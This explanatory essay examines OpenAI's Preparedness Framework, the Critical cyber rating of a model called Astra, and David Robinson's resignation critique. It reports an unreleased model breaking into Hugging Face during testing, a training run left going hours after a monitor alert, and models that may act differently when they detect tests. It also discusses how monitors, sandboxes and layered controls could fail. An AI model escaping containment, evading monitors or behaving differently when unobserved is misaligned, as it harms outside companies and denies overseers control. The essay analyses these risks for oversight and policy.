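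Before a release, staff run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, since a determined attacker may find a way around the refusals. They treat the score as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, because someone may later get better results from it. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders whom the company's leadership appoints for one-year terms. The group can ask for slower work, such as laboratory studies or tests by outside experts. If a model crosses a threshold, staff write a second report on the safeguards, and the group recommends whether to release the model. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

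OpenAI announces the rule before it knows how a particular model will score, as in the visa lottery that Robinson and his co-authors redesigned in *Accountable Algorithms*. But here the same company writes the rule, applies it and can change it.

### Astra reaches the Critical level

OpenAI first faced a possible Critical model in August 2026. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reported that after tests over the previous few days, the company could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had crossed the Critical threshold. OpenAI moved Astra's testing into more isolated environments, paused any internal work with the model that did not yet meet the new security rules, and began monitoring everything Astra did as an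 agent.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the possible Critical rating and the break-in during testing as signs of growing risk. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring used about 20% extra computing power and was meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. OpenAI also paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold.

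OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, the first the company had given any model. Two days later OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explained that the company had first strengthened its protections against harmful cyber activity. OpenAI also restricted access to the strongest cyber functions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI accepted this would block some legitimate work by organisations trying to find their own weaknesses.

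The framework affected what OpenAI did, since the company slowed training and used a good deal of computing power on a risk it had defined years earlier. The framework worked less well as an advance plan. In the 2025 version, OpenAI had promised another update before any model reached Critical, but it announced the rewrite eleven days after warning that Astra might already have reached that level. How strictly OpenAI followed its rule about halting development depends on whether the measures it introduced that August amount to the missing Critical standard, which OpenAI itself judges.

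### The rival clause and other criticisms

Critics had anticipated much of this. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", partly because it barely specifies the level of assurance OpenAI must reach. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" a risk, but OpenAI doesn't quantify "sufficiently". The critique also objected that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities, and that only the cyber category requires safeguards against a model that itself pursues harmful ends.

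The most contentious change lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, although it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk".

OpenAI reasons that its safeguards prevent less harm once a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, because anyone bent on misuse can switch to the rival's model. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company use the clause only if it rigorously confirms that the risk has changed, publicly announces the adjustment, judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and remains more protective than the rival.

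These are real constraints, and the public announcement matters most because outsiders could hold OpenAI to it. But a cut from 99 to 60 would still leave OpenAI more protective than the rival. OpenAI would also decide for itself, under commercial pressure, whether the cut meaningfully raised the overall risk. If every laboratory adopted the same clause, they could all lower their safeguards nearly to the level of the least careful one.

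Another complaint was that the 2025 version dropped persuasion, which the first version had tracked. OpenAI argued that persuasion needs a response from society as a whole, that its usage rules already cover political manipulation, and that persuasion does not fit its definition of severe harm. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that society has to respond but did not think this excused OpenAI. He noted that the old Critical level described content able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief. The objection has some merit, since an AI that persuasive could plausibly do severe harm, though the harm would be harder to measure than that of a break-in.

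A policy like this also depends on who carries it out. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). When Heidecke left, the company placed its safety staff under a vice-president for both research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said this would bring them into decisions earlier. According to The Next Web, critics argue that a safety team within research is less independent and has less power to delay or block a product.

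### A company's reports on itself

The public mostly sees the results of this process in system cards, the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its major models. Robinson oversaw the reports for 12 frontier launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Accounts of his departure do not list the launches, so it is unclear whether Astra was among them. Its card does show how the format had developed by the time he left.

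OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) starts with a short safety overview, the training data and OpenAI's own use of the model. It then covers ordinary failures, such as false statements, poor health advice and unsuitable answers to users under 18. Other tests check whether the model can be tricked into breaking its rules, directly or through instructions hidden in material it reads. More than twenty pages cover whether Astra obeys restrictions and is honest about its work. In one test, staff give it a broken search tool to see whether it reports the fault. Nearly thirty more pages cover whether people can still detect bad behaviour by reading the model's written reasoning. The Preparedness results do not begin until page 71. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, also contributed tests.

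Much of the card draws on the internal reports that go to the Safety Advisory Group. Under the framework, OpenAI must publish what it tested, the results in each tracked area and its reasons for releasing the model, along with its safeguards if the model is past the High capability threshold. Robinson's team had to explain that material so that outsiders could follow it, which is close to what he meant by transparency in *Voices in the Code*.

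OpenAI can redact or summarise the published results to protect intellectual property or safety. It chooses the tests and the scores that count as a warning, and it brings in outside evaluators when it thinks a release deserves deeper testing and they are available. Readers cannot easily repeat the main capability tests, because OpenAI runs them on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, while the public gets a version that refuses more often. The cryptographic proofs in *Accountable Algorithms* could in principle show that a company had run an announced test on the model it released, but not that the test was a good one.

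Time is also short. Astra went from a first warning to public release in 27 days. In that time, OpenAI had to confirm the rating, build and test the safeguards, and write the card. The 2025 framework already cited more frequent launches as a reason to rely on automated tests. A kidney allocation rule stays in place for years, long enough for an independent registry to study its effects, but the next AI model may arrive before outsiders have finished studying the last one.

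Even so, the Astra card includes findings that a purely promotional document would leave out. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed that Astra had found unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system and had built working attacks on them. OpenAI also reported a substantial decline in how well people can monitor the model through its reasoning. This counts against OpenAI, which was relying on the same kind of monitoring to keep Astra safe. Without the card, outsiders would probably not have learned of the decline so soon, and critics would have had fewer specific claims to challenge.

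The internal tests can also stop a launch. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in the week Robinson's resignation became public, OpenAI shelved another Astra model after it failed the company's safety tests.

Six weeks later OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside the company. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce are to examine how the company's models behave and how well its safeguards and monitoring work. The arrangement has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The assessors have a chance to see evidence that a system card leaves out, though they are there at OpenAI's invitation.

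## Resignation in 2026: the case against trial and error

Robinson was still hiring on 10 September 2026, when he advertised on X for a "safety transparency editor", according to *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a detailed but excitable account of his resignation by the Chinese outlet 新智元. Less than a month later he had left. Business Insider broke the news, and an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed it on 2 October, according to *原OpenAI安全负责人戴维·罗宾逊“炮轰”老东家* by the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026). *The Atlantic* published his essay explaining the decision on 3 October.

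OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the same week, saying that they had broken its rules on sensitive information. TechCrunch's report on Robinson did not link the dismissals to his resignation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until July, complained that the company had not said what kind of information was involved, 凤凰网 reported.

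In the essay, Robinson agreed with others who had quit that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". He put less weight than they did on missing rules and more on OpenAI's working culture, which he called "broken". He discussed the argument with Ezra Klein of the New York Times on 7 October and with NPR's Scott Simon on 10 October, in an interview titled *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026).

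### Learning from failures

Robinson mainly criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing systems in steps and correcting problems found in use. He called this trial and error, and acknowledged that OpenAI "has thrived" on it. But he objected that the method needs failures because the company learns from them. Bot Mutiny quotes him as saying that the approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that "the scale of those failures is growing as systems get more capable".

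Three months before Robinson joined, OpenAI published its case for gradual release, *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023). In it, chief executive Sam Altman argued that people and governments need time to adjust to powerful AI, and that a company learns most by releasing weaker systems first, while its mistakes are still small. A laboratory that worked in private and then released something very powerful would have only one chance to get it right. This is a good argument, since no team of testers can anticipate everything that hundreds of millions of users will try. Robinson's own study of how ChatGPT responds to users' names drew on conversations that existed only because the product was already in wide use.

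Altman also wrote in his post that OpenAI would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted. Robinson in effect thinks it has. The disagreement is partly about whether failures are becoming rarer faster than they are becoming worse. Suppose a new generation of models fails half as often as the last, but each failure does ten times the damage. The expected damage is then five times higher, even though the safeguards have improved. If the models failed only a twentieth as often, the expected damage would fall by half. Neither Robinson nor OpenAI has offered figures that would settle which case is closer to the truth.

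An average also hides the possibility of a failure that nobody can correct. On this point Robinson cited Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI who helped to develop the standard way of training models on human feedback. Christiano had joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety and security committee on 9 September. According to 新智元, he wrote on joining that the rapid acceleration of AI carried a real risk of catastrophic, irreversible loss of control in the very near future. This is one expert's judgement, and he gave no measurement to support it, but OpenAI had just put him on the committee and could hardly dismiss his view as that of an uninformed outsider.

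### Two incidents inside the laboratory

Robinson gave two examples from OpenAI's own recent record. In the first, an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. 新智元 summarises the essay as saying that OpenAI let a group of AI agents out by mistake, while OpenAI's own account describes an underestimated, unmonitored model. The two are compatible, since one model can run as many agents, but OpenAI's account shows a failure of judgement as well as of equipment. Whether the company had taken security seriously before the breach was still disputed in September, when its president, Greg Brockman, debated the question in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*.

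The second incident came after OpenAI had tightened its defences. By Robinson's account, a monitor raised an alert during a training run, but nothing shut the model down automatically, and staff stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI's 30-minute target for raising an alarm would not have helped much, because the long delay came after the alarm. Two and a half hours is a long time to leave a suspect program running when it can act much faster than the people watching it, though there are reasons to have a person make the decision, since alarms can be false and stopping a large training run is expensive.

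Neither incident happened in a product that OpenAI had launched. This weakens the argument as Robinson puts it, because iterative deployment is a policy about releasing systems, and a slower launch schedule would not by itself have prevented either failure. It is also a problem for OpenAI, because the best argument for iterative deployment does little to excuse the failures Robinson chose. That argument is that the public gets time to adapt when a company releases a modest chatbot and improves it. Nobody gets that benefit when an unreleased model breaks into another company's computers, and Hugging Face had not agreed to the risk.

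### The pace of launches

Robinson wrote that his former colleagues at OpenAI "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*). But he complained that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" and so falls short of the care he thought it needed. People who are always preparing the next release have little time to consider large changes to how they work.

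In comments to Business Insider, which IT之家 relayed, Robinson compared the work to a ballet, with every department's efforts converging at the same moment and adrenaline running through the whole process. He found it contradictory that OpenAI kept issuing warnings about its models and then trained and deployed them. In September the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for extreme caution about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help make themselves more capable. Altman had also said that the industry needed to control its pace. Robinson said that work inside the company still continued at full speed.

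OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving its live monitoring of models, and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra that week and paused some training in August, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that work never slowed. A company that cared only about the next launch would probably have released the model despite its test results.

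A test just before release comes late, however, because staff have already been running the model for some time, which is when both of Robinson's incidents happened. GPT-6 Astra's release so soon after its Critical rating also fits his description better than the company's, despite the protections OpenAI had added. The promise to keep capability within what the company can manage is the most important part of the reply and the hardest to check. The introduction to Cheeky Pint's 29 October interview with Altman, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026), describes the sandboxing of superhuman models as an unsolved safety dilemma. Sandboxing means running a program in an isolated environment it cannot escape. If OpenAI does not yet know how to do this for much stronger models, keeping its promise would mean not building them until it does.

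### Reactors and airports

Robinson wrote that in three and a half years he had never, to his knowledge, met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe, running a reactor without a meltdown or helping a financial system to grow without collapsing. He wanted laboratories that build frontier models to work more like nuclear power stations or busy airports, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning", a phrase Chen quoted. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do", he wrote, and he thought the companies should learn from those people.

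Layered safeguards are independent protections, set up so that a single failure does not cause a disaster. Suppose a model under test tries to attack an outside company. The network might block the connection, a monitor might detect the attempt, and an automatic switch might stop the model when the monitor raises an alarm. If each protection fails once in 100 attempts, and the failures are unrelated, all three will fail about once in a million attempts. In the training run that Robinson described, the monitor worked but there was no automatic switch, so the outcome depended on how quickly somebody acted.

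The calculation assumes that the failures are unrelated. If a capable model finds one flaw that lets it past both the network block and the monitor, those two layers provide no more protection than one. Reactors have the same problem, since a single flood or power cut can disable several safety systems at once. Unlike a flood, a model trained to find flaws in software may search for such weaknesses. Copying the number of layers from another industry would therefore not be enough, and a laboratory would have to attack its own protections to learn whether they fail separately.

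Robinson's remark about his colleagues is limited evidence. One employee does not meet everybody in a large company, even after working there longer than most, and a company without such specialists can bring them in as consultants. But Robinson's job was to collect and explain the safety work of many teams, so if such specialists had been shaping OpenAI's launches, he would probably have come across some of them.

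Another objection is that aviation and nuclear power also learned by trial and error, so it is misleading to present them as having planned their way to safety from the start. Investigators made flying safer by studying crashes. American reactor operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants only after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The term "safety culture", which is close to what Robinson found missing at OpenAI, entered the nuclear industry through the international investigation of Chernobyl.

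His proposal survives this, since one industry can learn from another's accidents without having its own. The nuclear example also shows how an accident can harm the industry responsible. Gruber (2026), a technology blogger, quotes an essay's argument that the nuclear industry talked over the public for two decades and had built up no trust by the time its accidents came. Alvin Weinberg, a nuclear pioneer, admitted in 1976 that public acceptance was a question "that we missed rather badly". According to the essay, more than a hundred planned American reactors were cancelled after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Utilities had already begun to drop orders in the 1970s as costs rose and demand for electricity slowed, so accidents were not the only cause. Slow planning also has drawbacks. People who think nuclear regulation went too far argue that it left the United States burning more coal,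 and a similar delay in AI could hold back useful medicine and science.

Robinson's own description of AI raises perhaps the most serious difficulty with the comparison. *Ex-AI Employee David Robinson Says They Built 'Alien Mind'* (Leeman, 2026) reports that when Klein asked him what AI is, he replied, "An alien mind". "It is a thing we grew. We did not engineer it", he said, adding that nobody fundamentally knows why pre-training works. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of examples, before its makers adjust how it behaves. Reactor designers understand the physics well enough to calculate how hot a core will get if a pump stops. If AI developers have no comparable theory of their models, people from the nuclear industry can teach them how to plan, check and report mistakes, but cannot tell them what the model will do.

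### Behaviour when nobody is watching

That gap may explain why Robinson proposed not only borrowing from other industries but also developing a new science that could establish whether models make safe choices when nobody is watching. He wanted this science before companies build markedly stronger systems.

Ordinary testing cannot answer that question on its own. Suppose staff put a model through 3,000 tests and it never misbehaves. If real use is like the tests, they can be 95% confident, by a standard statistical rule, that the model misbehaves less than about once in 1,000 uses. But if the model can tell a test from real use and acts differently, the 3,000 good results put no limit on how often it misbehaves in real use. More tests of the same kind would not fix this. Researchers would need to make the tests indistinguishable from real use, or find out from the model's internal workings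 why it behaves as it does. Robinson's worry follows naturally from his old job, because the safety reports he oversaw consisted largely of test results.

The demand is vague about when the science would be good enough. Taken strictly, it could stop progress indefinitely, since no developer can prove that a complex system will always behave well. Under a weaker version, companies would have to show before each large increase in capability that their tests can catch a model deliberately trained to misbehave in secret. This seems workable, but it would provide much less assurance than people expect from an airliner.

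Two days later, Klein's next guest, Arvind Narayanan, disputed the idea of an alien mind. Narayanan directs the Princeton centre where Robinson was once associate director. The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026) introduces his argument, made with Sayash Kapoor, that AI is similar enough to earlier revolutionary technologies for society to have a road map for dealing with it. Robinson also looks to older technologies for guidance, so the disagreement is narrower than it may appear. They seem to differ on how far that guidance goes, since Robinson thinks that controlling stronger models will take knowledge that no earlier industry had to develop.

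### Pressure from outside

After more than three years of trying to improve OpenAI's safety work from within, Robinson concluded that the push for safety would have to come from outside the AI companies. Josh Marshall of Talking Points Memo, who watched the Klein interview, took Robinson's basic argument to be that government regulation is necessary, with rules weighted as heavily towards safety as those for nuclear power and aviation.

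That remedy is in some tension with an essay about culture, because a regulator cannot order employees to worry about the right things in the way it can order a company to install an automatic shutdown switch. Regulation can still change what a company rewards. If a laboratory needed an outside body's permission to start a large training run, the run could not begin until the safety case was finished, and managers would have a reason to give the team preparing it time and experienced staff.

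Alternatively, companies could agree to slow down together, since one that pauses alone may fall behind. Hundreds of OpenAI employees had asked in July for government measures to slow AI development, and in September Altman backed a call from Dario Amodei, the head of rival Anthropic, for the companies to coordinate. Around the time OpenAI paused its largest reinforcement-learning work, Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM Highlights* carried an appeal for Anthropic to show solidarity during the pause. Such appeals would be unnecessary if companies could rely on one another to wait, which is a point in favour of Robinson's view that somebody outside the industry has to set the pace.

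### A sceptic's change of mind

Marshall reports that Robinson joined OpenAI in 2023 sceptical of both triumphant claims for AI and predictions of doom. After three years there, he had decided that he could not be sure the arguments about catastrophic risk were wrong, though they had not convinced him. In the week of the Klein interview, news coverage also recalled Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone within a decade. Robinson told Klein, "I think we are going to survive", but added that the technology could do a great deal of harm.

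Marshall found Robinson more credible because he came from outside both Silicon Valley and the movement most concerned with extinction. He also suspected that Robinson had absorbed some of OpenAI's assumptions, because of how Robinson and Klein talked about "intelligence" and "rogue behavior". Marshall thought strict safety rules would be sensible whether advanced AI is inherently dangerous or its developers are just careless, so the distinction made little difference for policy. That seems right for security and monitoring, but less so for Robinson's proposal to wait for a new science, which would be hard to justify if carelessness were the only problem.

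Robinson acknowledged that publicly resigning from an AI company had become something of a cliché, and some readers treated his resignation as one. 凤凰网 collected comments saying that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should disclose how many shares they hold and have sold. One commenter on Hacker News joked that such people speak freely once they have made enough money. Disclosure would be a reasonable rule, consistent with the openness Robinson has asked of others. But an employee who still holds shares has a financial reason to keep quiet, since a convincing attack on the company could lower their value. Wealth may explain why someone can afford to resign, but it has no bearing on whether the training run continued for two and a half hours after the alert.

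Other readers welcomed the essay for treating safety as a practical subject with its own literature and established methods. J. Nathan Matias, the Cornell researcher who had questioned the framing of the kidney debate at the panel on Robinson's book, called him one of the wisest and most pragmatic people he knew. Matias (2026) wrote that when such a person decides a problem is "too endemic to solve from the inside", others should notice and act. Matias knows Robinson well and was vouching for him, so his post is better evidence of Robinson's reputation than of conditions at OpenAI.
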